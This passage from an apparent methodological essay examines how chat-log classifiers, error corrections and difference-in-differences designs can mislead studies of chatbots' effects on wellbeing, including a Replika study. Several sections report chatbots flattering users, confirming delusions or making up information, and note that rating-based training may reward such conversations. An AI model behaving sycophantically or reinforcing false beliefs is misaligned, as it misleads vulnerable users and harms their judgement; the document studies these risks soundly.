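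Phang and colleagues recognised that many of their classifiers examined the chatbot's messages, so a more affectionate chatbot could trigger them whatever the user did. OpenAI's October 2025 update could also affect labels in this way, since it trained the model to recognise distress and direct people to help. Labelling only the users' messages would reduce the problem, but people also respond to what the chatbot asks. For example, a user might type "no, I'm not going to hurt myself" only because the chatbot brought up self-harm.

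The classifier can also change when its developer updates the language model behind it. Dobi and colleagues recommend using one version where possible and checking it regularly against human labels. False alarms tend to raise the measured level of rare content, so the researchers treat any sudden rise as suspect until they have relabelled the same posts and experts have checked the most influential ones.

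### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know a classifier's error rates, they can work backwards from the share it flags. That share is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

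true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the old model this is (0.00634 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.0015, or 0.15%, which is correct.

The formula also shows how uncertain OpenAI's figure could be. If 0.15% was the share of users its system flagged, and the system had 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the true share would be about 0.06%, or roughly 450,000 people. If the system made no false alarms but caught only half the cases, the true share would be 0.3%, or 2.4 million people.

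To use the correction for a rare label, researchers need to know the specificity very precisely. If they hand-check 1,000 harmless conversations and the true false-alarm rate is 0.5%, they should expect five false alarms but could easily get anywhere from one to ten. With ten, they would estimate the rate at 1%, and the formula would give a negative number of suicidal users. Estimating the rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 76,000 conversations. Some tests are much smaller. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a crisis detector on 40 Reddit posts, only ten of which showed no crisis. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless post in five would still have an 11% chance of getting all ten right.

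The correction can also make a comparison worse. If the developer applies the old model's error rates to the new model's 0.83%, the formula gives a true share of 0.37%. This turns a false increase of a third into one of about 150%, because the formula subtracts only the old number of false alarms and counts the extra ones as real distress. Comparisons between groups can have the same problem. If teenagers joke about dying more than adults do, the classifier will probably make more false alarms about teenagers, and a shared correction will exaggerate the difference.

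*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used language models to grade other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, and its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that assumed the same error rates for both models increased the estimated gap to 33 points. Estimating the error rates separately for each model avoided this confident mistake, but the resulting interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which is too wide to be useful.

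### Hand-labelling a random sample

A more reliable approach is to have people label a random sample from each period or group in the comparison. In its simplest form, *prediction-powered inference* is

corrected share = classifier's share in all conversations + (human share − classifier's share in the sample)

Suppose a classifier labels 3.0% of a million conversations as lonely. In a random sample of 5,000 of them, it labels 3.1% as lonely, while human readers label 2.2%. The corrected share is 3.0 + (2.2 − 3.1) = 2.1%. This correction works whatever the reason for the classifier's errors, as long as the sample is random and the readers are right. When a new model comes out, the researchers draw a new sample so that the correction reflects the classifier's new errors.

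A refinement called PPI++ gives the classifier less weight when its labels are poor, so if the classifier is useless, the estimate comes almost entirely from the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8, so it did not fully correct for a very poor grader.

For rare labels, a random sample of 5,000 is still too small, since at 0.15% it would contain only seven or eight true cases. Egami and colleagues addressed this with *design-based supervised learning*, which they introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). Researchers can hand-label some conversations more often than others, as long as they know each one's chance of selection and that chance is never zero. In a simple version, every hand-labelled conversation gets the value

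classifier's label + (human label − classifier's label) / chance of selection

where a label is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Conversations that nobody checked keep the classifier's label, and the average of all the values is the estimate. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes that the results remain valid however biased the classifier is.

In the suicide example, people might read the conversations of 2,000 flagged users and 10,000 unflagged users under each model. Under the old model, they would confirm about 426 of the 2,000 flags, which implies 1,350 true cases among all 6,340 flagged users. Under the new model, they would confirm only about 324, but this also implies 1,350 true cases because 8,340 users are flagged. In each unflagged sample, they would find one or two missed cases, each representing about 100 users. Both estimates would be around 1,500, so the false increase would disappear.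 However, the estimates depend so much on those one or two cases that the comparison could easily miss a real change smaller than about a quarter.

Checking classifier labels by hand requires people to read private conversations, which privacy filters are meant to prevent. Phang and colleagues analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations without human review, and validated each classifier only on a small set of internal examples. Developers could ask users for permission, but those who agree may write about different things from those who refuse.

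Human readers also disagree with each other. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between experts was 93% on some texts but only 60% on those where language models gave conflicting labels. Borderline conversations may have no clear right answer for a classifier to match.

### Do the labels match human judgement?

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to chatbots. On 560 messages, the kappa between a language model's labels and those of the majority of human readers was 0.57. The readers' agreement with one another was 0.61 on a similar measure, so the model did nearly as well as another person would have.

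They also read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal flags (85%) but only 82 of 133 violent ones (62%). Only 12 of the 391,562 messages in the logs were falsely flagged as suicidal, so a strict cutoff can apparently keep false alarms rare. But the researchers did not check the unflagged messages for missed cases, and they note that people may use euphemisms for suicide.

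Clinicians and language models seem to agree most on obvious cases. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), both rated chatbots' responses to simulated users. They agreed more when clinicians judged the user's suicide risk to be imminent, although the numbers were small. Their most common disagreement was over responses that the clinician considered best practice but the language model rated as having a high potential for harm.

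Classifiers and human readers agree poorly on some labels. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a language model labelled whether users had completed their tasks, and its kappa with two human readers was 0.29 and 0.12. The model's labels mostly reflected whether the user had a concrete task at all. The two readers agreed about as poorly with each other, at 0.25, which suggests that the label was unclear.

Comparing labels with users' own reports is a harder test. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in their own social media posts, then had strangers and language models guess those emotions. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The language models, which are now old, generally did better than the strangers, so at least some of the difficulty probably comes from how little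 a post reveals.

Tieleman and colleagues did much better with depression. Among 422 users held out of training, their model identified 92% of those who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, with a specificity of 64%. About 91% of its flags were correct, but flagging everyone would have been correct 80% of the time, because most of the app's users were depressed.

In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 766 volunteers who used ChatGPT, a general chatbot. A quarter of them scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, a version of the questionnaire without the item on suicidal thoughts. If the mental health app's model had the same error rates in this group, fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

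Sehgal and colleagues tried to identify the volunteers with more symptoms from the language in their logs. Given one person from each group, their best model would pick the one with more symptoms 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A language model labelled more conversations as being about loneliness or isolation among people with more symptoms, but still only 2.2% on average, against 0.8% among the rest. The researchers had not validated these labels.

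## Can labelled chat logs show an effect on users' lives?

Even if a classifier correctly labelled every conversation that showed sadness, loneliness or affection for the chatbot, a developer still wouldn't know whether the chatbot had made anyone's life better or worse. Chat logs cover only the time people spend in the chat, and they don't show how those people would have felt without the chatbot.

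### Feeling better by the end of a chat

The most encouraging result from chat logs comes from Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). Anthropic took about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 and kept the 2.9% in which people came to Claude for emotional or personal reasons, such as relationship advice, coaching, counselling or company. A language model rated the tone of the user's first three and last three messages, from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), in conversations where the user had sent at least six. Conversations ended slightly more positively than they began on average, but the most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were rare. Anthropic was reassured to find no clear downward spirals, but did not claim lasting benefits.

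The tone of a message can differ from its writer's wellbeing. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) instructs the model to ignore the subject and rate only the feeling expressed, and gives "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message. That rule is sensible for measuring tone, but a developer who treated the score as a measure of wellbeing would count this message as a sign that the user was doing well.

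People also tend to state the problem first and then discuss it in more neutral language, as Anthropic points out in a footnote. Someone who begins with "my boss humiliated me" and ends with "can you shorten the second paragraph?" has gone from negative to neutral language, perhaps without feeling any better. The comparison leaves out anyone who found the first reply upsetting and closed the window before reaching six messages.

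Even a real improvement in mood may have nothing to do with the chatbot. People often open a chat because they are upset, and bad moods usually pass. Suppose Ana's mood varies around its usual level and she opens a chat only when it is more than one SD below that level. On average it will then be about 1.5 SD below. If her mood now and her mood an hour later correlate at r, then without any chatbot

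expected improvement = (1 − r) × distance below her usual mood

With r = 0.6, her mood improves by 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 SD in an hour without any help. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. If talking to the chatbot reduced that improvement to 0.4 SD, its effect would be −0.2 SD, but her log would still show her feeling better after every chat.

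A user may also feel better because the chatbot agreed with them. Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, which Anthropic acknowledges could entrench users' existing views. If Claude agrees that a user's partner is entirely to blame for an argument, the user may leave the chat happier, but the relationship may get worse. In Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), the physician Eric Topol said that brief relief from anxiety or depression is not the goal and that large, longer trials should look for durable benefits.

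### Who chooses which chat

In OpenAI's log study, a difference in who chooses voice could be mistaken for an effect of voice. In an early sample of 398,707 conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most of their emotional labels were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial published beside the log study, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotion. They concluded that people looking for emotional engagement tend to choose voice.

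The trial doesn't prove that selection explains the whole gap, because participants had to use a mode they might not have picked, often to discuss set topics. Phang and colleagues expected this to dampen emotional use. Still, a developer with only the logs could have badly misjudged its own product.

Choosing to use a chatbot may also change how well it works. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compared conversations with an AI and with human listeners, and found that the AI gave better support only when people had chosen to talk to it. People chose to have nearly every conversation in an ordinary log, so a benefit found there might not extend to someone whose employer or insurer offers a chatbot in place of a person.

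Across the 3 million conversations in the main analysis, every emotional label was more common among the heaviest voice users than in the random sample, and some were more than twice as common. Even among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, most people rarely or never triggered most labels. Only the top tenth triggered them regularly, including a few people who did so in more than half of their conversations. The logs don't show whether heavy use causes attachment or results from it.

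The researchers also followed these people for up to three months. For everyone with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the share of each day's conversations that had a given label. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group had rising lines. A rise could be due to the chatbot or to something else in the person's life, such as a divorce, and Phang and colleagues say they knew too little about people's lives to tell. Some of the falling lines may again be due to regression to the mean, because people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use.

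### People who come and go

When people stop using a chatbot, their logs end. In the year-long study of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues could still ask people who had quit how they were doing. A log could show when those people left, but not whether they left because they had recovered, the chatbot had upset them or they were bored.

The arrival of new users can be just as misleading. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* compared daily samples of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot with the full histories of 11,905 people over six months of 2024. Simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of conversations, but individuals hardly changed their habits. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individuals, and came mainly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. The overall fall could therefore be mistaken for people learning to use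 the chatbot for harder tasks.

The share of users who write about being lonely could rise simply because new people join. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's 1,000 users write about being lonely, and then 500 people join, of whom 11% do. The overall share rises to 7%, although nobody has become lonelier.

Logs also leave out most of what people do elsewhere. If someone's ChatGPT conversations become less emotional, they may be feeling better, or they may have started taking their problems to Character.AI. The log doesn't show whether they spent Saturday with friends or stayed in to chat. OpenAI lacked even basic user information it would have liked to adjust for, such as gender and familiarity with AI.

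### Rare harms and a rising trend

The largest log study of possible harm is by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, who used 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a chatbot might leave people with false beliefs, with judgements that don't reflect their own values, or acting against those values. They call this disempowerment. Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could have this result. Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases in its summary of the study:

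| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusional belief or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, compared with under 1% of those about software.

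The researchers then searched for signs that this potential had become real. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say they regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice will never tell the chatbot. But the figures could also overestimate Claude's effect, because a user who thanks Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy might have come to believe in it anyway.

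Users' ratings were a poor guide to these risks. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential were rated more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or its scripts. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave favourable ratings, presumably because they didn't think the beliefs were false. Training a model to earn thumbs up could therefore reward some of the worst conversations. These comparisons are also observational, so we don't know how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

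Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in over 500,000 rated conversations, because Anthropic keeps unrated ones for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The new models could explain the rise, but it continued over several months instead of coming all at once, and there are other explanations.

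A shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. Relationships and other high-risk topics became more common, but the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have begun rating conversations.

Better models could also have raised the share by reducing complaints about simple mistakes. If users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are such complaints and 30 are potentially disempowering, the share is 3%. If a more capable model reduces the complaints to 100, users rate only 700 conversations, and the same 30 make up 4.3% of them, a relative increase of more than 40%. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations and think several probably contributed.

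### Moods that move together

Anthropic (2026) has published early results from the three outside groups that studied its logs through the privacy filter described earlier. Researchers at Stanford found that in over half of the conversations in their sample, people gave Claude tasks with real consequences, and that people usually directed the work themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is estimating how much time Claude saves programmers. The project closest to a study of wellbeing is from the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, which studied how people seem to feel while using Claude.

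In the Oxford group's early results, users' apparent feelings correlated with Claude's behaviour. Users were more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. They engaged more intellectually when Claude was eccentric and seemed satisfied when it gave straightforward help.

Claude's manner may well change people's moods, but this alone doesn't show that it does. A refusal probably causes some of the pushback that follows it, but an aggressive user may also ask for things that Claude refuses, and a cheerful one may draw warmer replies. The task could influence both sides, since planning a birthday party will tend to produce a happier user and a warmer chatbot than disputing a medical bill. The Oxford group also found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment formed much the same patterns as in a study of ordinary web browsing, so some of these feelings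 may have little to do with chatbots in particular.

Putting the messages in order would help, but it would not show that Claude's warmth made users happier. If Claude is warm in its second reply and the user is happier in their third message, the user's good mood in the first message could explain both. The researchers also could not see whether people who talked to a warmer Claude felt better the next week, because each study used its own random sample of conversations and Anthropic did not support following the same people over time.

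There is some experimental evidence that users don't simply copy the chatbot's mood. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the chatbot expressed more emotion with a more engaging voice than with a neutral one, but Phang and colleagues did not see the same pattern in what users said. Even so, if a developer makes its chatbot warmer, users might write more warmly in return. Their messages would then score better for tone whether or not their lives had improved.

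### What logs are good for

Despite these problems, researchers can find things in logs that they would miss in surveys and trials. Severe action distortion occurs in about 1 in 6,000 conversations, so 1.5 million conversations should contain about 250 examples. A trial in which 1,000 people had six conversations each should contain about one.

Logs also record what people did, without relying on their memory or self-image. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users in 2025, and about 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But among the 237 who shared their chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Both figures can be true because a person can come mainly for entertainment and sometimes want company. The survey question alone would have made companionship look much less common than it was.

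Labelled chat logs are well suited to measuring how common a type of conversation is, but a developer would need to link conversations by user to tell how many people have them. Suppose 100,000 people have 1.3 million conversations, of which 1,000 show severe reality distortion. If each of the 1,000 comes from a different person, 1% of users are affected. If 50 people have 20 each, only 0.05% are affected, but those people may be in serious trouble.

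The answer also depends on which conversations count as emotional use. When Anthropic checked its categories for emotional use, 14% of emotionally significant conversations fell outside all of them. These conversations often involved requests for medical information or help interpreting dreams. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) argues that research has neglected the more common case of someone who reveals a health worry or a religious question while asking for practical help. Statistics on emotional use might also miss a lonely person who asks for a recipe for one.

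Researchers can also use logs to decide what to test. The gap between voice and text suggested an experiment, which changed how OpenAI interpreted the gap. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was more common when users were vulnerable or dependent on Claude, which suggests that trials should recruit enough of these users to study them separately.

Logs are most directly useful for monitoring the chatbot itself, because its behaviour is in the text and the developer doesn't have to infer anything about the user's life. In a study of personal guidance, Anthropic sampled a million conversations and kept about 639,000 from different users. It reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic, or too ready to tell people what they wanted to hear, half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving guidance on relationships. This doesn't show that anyone's relationship improved, but a developer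 can know without a wellbeing study that some behaviour is bad, such as confirming a user's delusion that the neighbours are spying on them.

### Linking logs to surveys

With users' permission, researchers can combine logs with questions about life outside the chat. OpenAI made a start on this in November 2024 with a short survey of 4,076 ChatGPT users. Heavy voice users and randomly selected voice users gave only slightly different answers, although their conversations had differed much more. For about 400 of the heavy users, Phang and colleagues could compare the answers with labels on their conversations. People who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations labelled as emotional, which suggests that the labels captured something users would recognise. But the survey was mainly about how people saw ChatGPT, and it did not measure wellbeing with an established scale. Anthropic's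 later survey linked usage to questions about wellbeing, but had no comparison group.

A fuller study could address each of the gaps between logs and wellbeing, although none would close completely.

| Gap | What researchers could add | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Tone in a chat is not wellbeing | Established scales for loneliness, depression and life satisfaction | Errors in how people report their own feelings |
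| People choose when to chat | Brief mood questions at random times, including on days without a chat | Whatever led people to chat on some days and not others |
| Bad moods pass anyway | The later moods of people who were equally upset but didn't open a chat | Those people may have had a friend to call instead |
| Users leave | Surveys that continue after someone quits | People who also stop answering surveys |
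| Life elsewhere is unseen | Questions about other chatbots, time with friends and major events | Gradual changes that no question covers |
| The chatbot's style affects what users write | Wellbeing measured outside the chat | Users of a warmer chatbot may differ in other ways |

Asking users for permission to read their chats creates another selection problem. Only 237 of the 1,131 people in the 2025 Character.AI survey (21%) shared their chats, and people with the most private conversations may be the least willing to share. Zhang and colleagues corrected for differences between people who shared and people who didn't, but this correction has the same limits as their later one for people who dropped out. OpenAI was studying a voice mode that was at first available only on phones, but its survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, so people who used ChatGPT only on a phone never saw the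 survey.

Linking can give the exact date of someone's first message on the service, which they might misremember by months. It can't supply a pre-exposure baseline, but researchers who find an older record of the person's wellbeing need that date to judge whether the record could serve as one.

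## Can a missing baseline be rebuilt from old posts, records or memory?

People who didn't fill in a wellbeing questionnaire before trying a chatbot may have left other evidence of how they were doing, such as public forum posts about their lives, answers to a yearly household survey or medical records. They can also try to remember. Any of these could stand in for the missing baseline. Researchers can then use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among users.

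### Four numbers and an assumption

Suppose researchers find old loneliness scores, on the 3-to-9 scale, for people who later started using a chatbot and people who didn't.

| Average loneliness | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5.0 | 5.4 | +0.4 |
| Non-users | 4.0 | 4.3 | +0.3 |

estimated effect = (5.4 − 5.0) − (4.3 − 4.0) = 0.1

A survey taken only afterwards would show that users were 1.1 points lonelier than non-users, although most of that gap existed before they started using the chatbot. Researchers who followed only users would attribute a 0.4-point rise in loneliness to the chatbot, but non-users' loneliness rose by most of that amount too.

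The 0.1 is the chatbot's effect only under the *parallel trends assumption*, which is that without the chatbot, users' average loneliness would have changed by as much as non-users' did:

E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | D=1] = E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | D=0]

Nobody can observe how users' wellbeing would have changed without the chatbot, because they did use it. Researchers usually check whether wellbeing in the user and comparison groups moved together in earlier years. A match is reassuring, but it can't show that the two groups would have kept moving together without the chatbot.

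The parallel trends assumption allows users to be lonelier than non-users, as long as the gap would have stayed the same without the chatbot. *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022) gives a simple case in which each person has temporary ups and downs around a shared trend. Parallel trends then hold if, on average, the temporary part changes equally for adopters and non-adopters. It is therefore a problem if people sign up because they have had an unusually lonely month, but not if people who are always lonely are more likely to sign up.

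### Starting during a bad spell

Economists ran into this problem in studies of job training. In 1978 Orley Ashenfelter reported that people's earnings tended to fall shortly before they entered a programme, a pattern now called Ashenfelter's dip. Earnings would have partly recovered without the training, so a before-and-after comparison overstates its benefit.

People's wellbeing probably also dips before they start using chatbots. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, less connected people went on to use chatbots more. In interviews described in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, people often said they had turned to an AI companion during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship.

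Suppose people who usually score 4 for loneliness go through breakups, score 6 for two months, and then start using a chatbot. The chatbot has no effect on them, but they slowly recover and average 5 over the next year. A comparison group stays at 4 throughout.

| What counts as "before" | Before | Year after | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last month before starting | 6.0 | 5.0 | −1.0, a benefit |
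| The whole year before starting | 4.3 | 5.0 | +0.7, a harm |

If people start using a chatbot during a bad spell, a short "before" period makes the chatbot look responsible for their recovery, while a long one makes it look responsible for the part of the spell that came after they started. The result depends on how much of the spell falls on each side of the starting date.

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of 299 American adults who had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety when they began using a chatbot built for mental health. Within ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 SD and anxiety by 0.79 SD. These are large improvements, but without a comparison group the researchers couldn't tell how much of them was regression to the mean.

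Comparing users with non-users who were equally lonely just before the users adopted chatbots may still give a biased estimate. *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a simulation to show that difference-in-differences can stay biased after this kind of adjustment if people's lasting traits and recent outcomes both affect who adopts.

One way this can happen is through regression to the mean. Suppose that future users usually score 6 on a loneliness scale and non-users usually score 4, and researchers pick people from each group who recently scored 5. The future users were less lonely than usual at that point, and the non-users were lonelier than usual. If everyone then moves halfway back to their usual score, the users rise to 5.5 and the non-users fall to 4.5. A difference-in-differences estimate would show that the chatbot raised loneliness by one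 point, even though it had no effect.

Researchers therefore need to consider why people adopt chatbots, as well as whether the earlier trends look parallel. In *Selection and parallel trends*, Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) work out which kinds of selection are compatible with the parallel-trends assumption and offer ways to gauge how large the bias could be when it fails.

### Two years of Reddit posts

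In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild a baseline for users of Replika, an app that offers a virtual friend, mentor or romantic partner. They collected 47,923 posts from Reddit's largest Replika community, written by 10,643 people between January 2023 and February 2025. Of these people, 3,451 had written "my Replika" or "my Rep", which the researchers took as a sign of active use.

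Each person's treatment date was the day they first posted or commented in any of seven Replika communities. The researchers then gathered everything that person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after. They did the same for three comparison groups:

- people who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini
- people who used voice assistants such as Amazon Alexa
- people who had not posted about AI assistants at all

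People in the last group had no starting date, so the researchers gave them placebo dates, spread over the calendar almost exactly as the real ones were. A public event that made everyone on Reddit gloomier should then affect both groups about equally.

Classifiers estimated what share of each person's posts sounded lonely, depressed or suicidal. They make the kinds of errors described earlier, and those errors would matter most if they changed when people joined a Replika community.

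Replika users differed from other people on Reddit, so Yuan and colleagues used *propensity score matching* to find people with similar histories.

1. **Describe everyone before their date.** The researchers used how often people posted, the 500 most common words, the psychological categories those words fell into, and how much of their writing already showed grief, loneliness or other distress.
2. **Estimate a propensity score.** This is the probability that someone with a given history belongs to the Replika group, or P(D=1 | X). It reduces hundreds of characteristics to one number.
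3. **Sort people into strata with similar scores.** One stratum might hold people who each had about a 30% chance of being Replika users, some of whom were and some of whom weren't.
4. **Leave out people who have no good match.** After this, 1,984 of the 3,451 Replika users remained, in 70 strata.
5. **Check that the groups now look alike.** The largest imbalance fell from 0.42 to 0.23, where 0 would mean no difference, so the groups became more similar but not identical.
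6. **Compare outcomes within strata.** The researchers did this directly and also ran a difference-in-differences regression on daily data.

As with any adjustment, hidden confounders remain, such as a coming divorce that someone hasn't posted about.

The table gives difference-in-differences estimates from a draft of the paper with two comparison groups. For loneliness, depression and suicidal language, the figures appear to be percentage-point differences in the share of posts.

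| Language | Against users of other AI assistants | Against people who didn't post about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Grief: pleasantness of wording | +7.58 | −2.54 (not significant) |
| Grief: intensity of wording | +6.02 | −2.91 (not significant) |

The later version, with all three comparison groups, also reports more loneliness, depression and suicidal language among Replika users. The grief results are less solid because they depend on the comparison group. They are also easy to misread, since a higher pleasantness score means that people used more positive words when writing about grief, not that they grieved more.

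Some direct comparisons show much larger differences, with Replika users' lonely language coming out 106% higher in relative terms than that of users of other AI assistants and 63% higher than that of people who didn't post about AI. But Replika users' lonely language had barely changed (+0.03 on the paper's measure of change). The gap opened because lonely language fell in the comparison groups, by 0.47 and 0.30 respectively.

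The finding that Replika increased loneliness assumes that its users would otherwise have become less lonely, as the comparison groups did. Replika may have kept its users from recovering, but regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. To match lonely Replika users, the researchers needed people from the other groups whose posts were unusually lonely, and many of those people may just have been returning to normal.

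The two methods gave different results for depression. The direct comparison showed 5% less depressive language among Replika users than among users of other AI assistants, a difference that was not statistically significant, but the regression showed a significant increase.

### What a first post can't show

People may first post about Replika long after they start using it. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase one post that describes a Replika called Angel as a wonderful presence "over the past year". If this was the writer's first post in a Replika community, the whole year counted as "before" would be a year of use.

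Like a late first survey, this could hide part of an effect. For example, if using Replika immediately raised the share of lonely posts from 3% to 4%, but half of the people had already used it for a year before their first post, the group's average would be 3.5% before the treatment date and 4% after it. The study would then find only half of the true effect.

If loneliness was already rising in the months before the first post, Replika might have been affecting people before they posted, or a bad spell might have been driving them towards it. Data from those months don't show which explanation is right. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) cites earlier work showing that effects before the recorded date and non-parallel trends look the same in such data.

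People may also have had a particular reason to post when they did. Replika changed abruptly in early 2023, near the start of the sampling period, and *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) says the change left some users heartbroken. Someone who had used the app contentedly for years might have posted for the first time to complain about the change. The study would then wrongly attribute their distress to starting to use Replika.

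Another problem is that the researchers defined each person's treatment date as the day they first posted in a Replika community. People talk about companionship and loneliness in these communities, so joining one can change what someone writes even if their life stays the same.

A few posts in Replika communities could produce a rise this large. Suppose 3 of a person's 100 posts sounded lonely in the year before. In the year after, they write 5 posts in a Replika community, 1 of which sounds lonely, and 100 posts elsewhere, 3 of which do. The lonely share rises from 3% to about 3.8%, and that 0.8-point increase is larger than the 0.58-point estimate in the table. The researchers could test this by repeating the analysis without posts from Replika communities, but they don't report having done so.

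The study is also weak evidence about people who use Replika without posting about it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that people who post about it are probably more engaged and feel less stigma than other users. Requiring the words "my Replika" narrows the group further, because someone who tried the app for a week and hated it would be less likely to use that phrase.

The researchers defend the design by saying that the groups' trends did not diverge systematically before the treatment date. They judged this by eye from smoothed curves on a logarithmic scale, which could hide a short dip or peak just before people joined. The use of several comparison groups helps more. If Replika users had differed only from people with no interest in AI, a general difference between AI enthusiasts and everyone else could have explained the result.

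The researchers also interviewed 18 people who used AI companions. One said Replika was "enough" and that they no longer saw the need for friends, which suggests how a companion could make someone more isolated. But the interviews also support the bad-spell explanation, because many of these people had started using a companion at a difficult time.

Yuan and colleagues say they can't rule out unmeasured influences such as life events, and that their study "cannot establish a true causality". They describe a randomised trial as neither practical nor ethical here, although other researchers have randomised people's use of general chatbots. Their results are reasonable evidence that people's writing became bleaker, relative to that of similar people, around the time they joined a Replika community, but much weaker evidence about the effect of starting to use Replika.

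### Records kept for other reasons

Old records can cover people who never wrote about their feelings. Long-running household surveys are probably the best source, since many ask the same people about life satisfaction every year. If these surveys added a question about when people first used a chatbot, researchers could look up their scores from before that date. But yearly interviews can miss a bad spell. If someone answers in June, separates from their partner in January and starts using a chatbot in March, their last score before using it predates the separation.

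Health records can go back many years, but doctors rarely note when a patient starts using ChatGPT. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study that searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot". In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness, most often by strengthening delusions. The researchers could find only the cases that staff had written down, and they think the increase in recorded cases over time was partly due to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. They say the study doesn't show a direct causal link.

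Those 38 cases are worth knowing about, but 38 out of 54,000 is not the rate of harm, because most patients' chatbot use never entered their notes. With patients' permission, researchers could instead link health records to the date of each person's first message to a chatbot. They would still have to allow for the records containing the most detail about bad spells, because people see a doctor more when they are unwell.

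Records of behaviour can be much more frequent. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) used browsing data from over 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The data cover what people did on their home computers before ChatGPT came out and after they started using it.

Blank and colleagues recognised that people might start using ChatGPT because something in their lives had changed. Instead of simply comparing adopters with others, they used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects adoption but should affect the outcome in no other way. Their instrument was how much of a household's browsing in 2021 was on sites that did things a chatbot could later do. In its simplest form,

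effect of adoption = difference in outcome between high- and low-exposure households / difference in adoption between them

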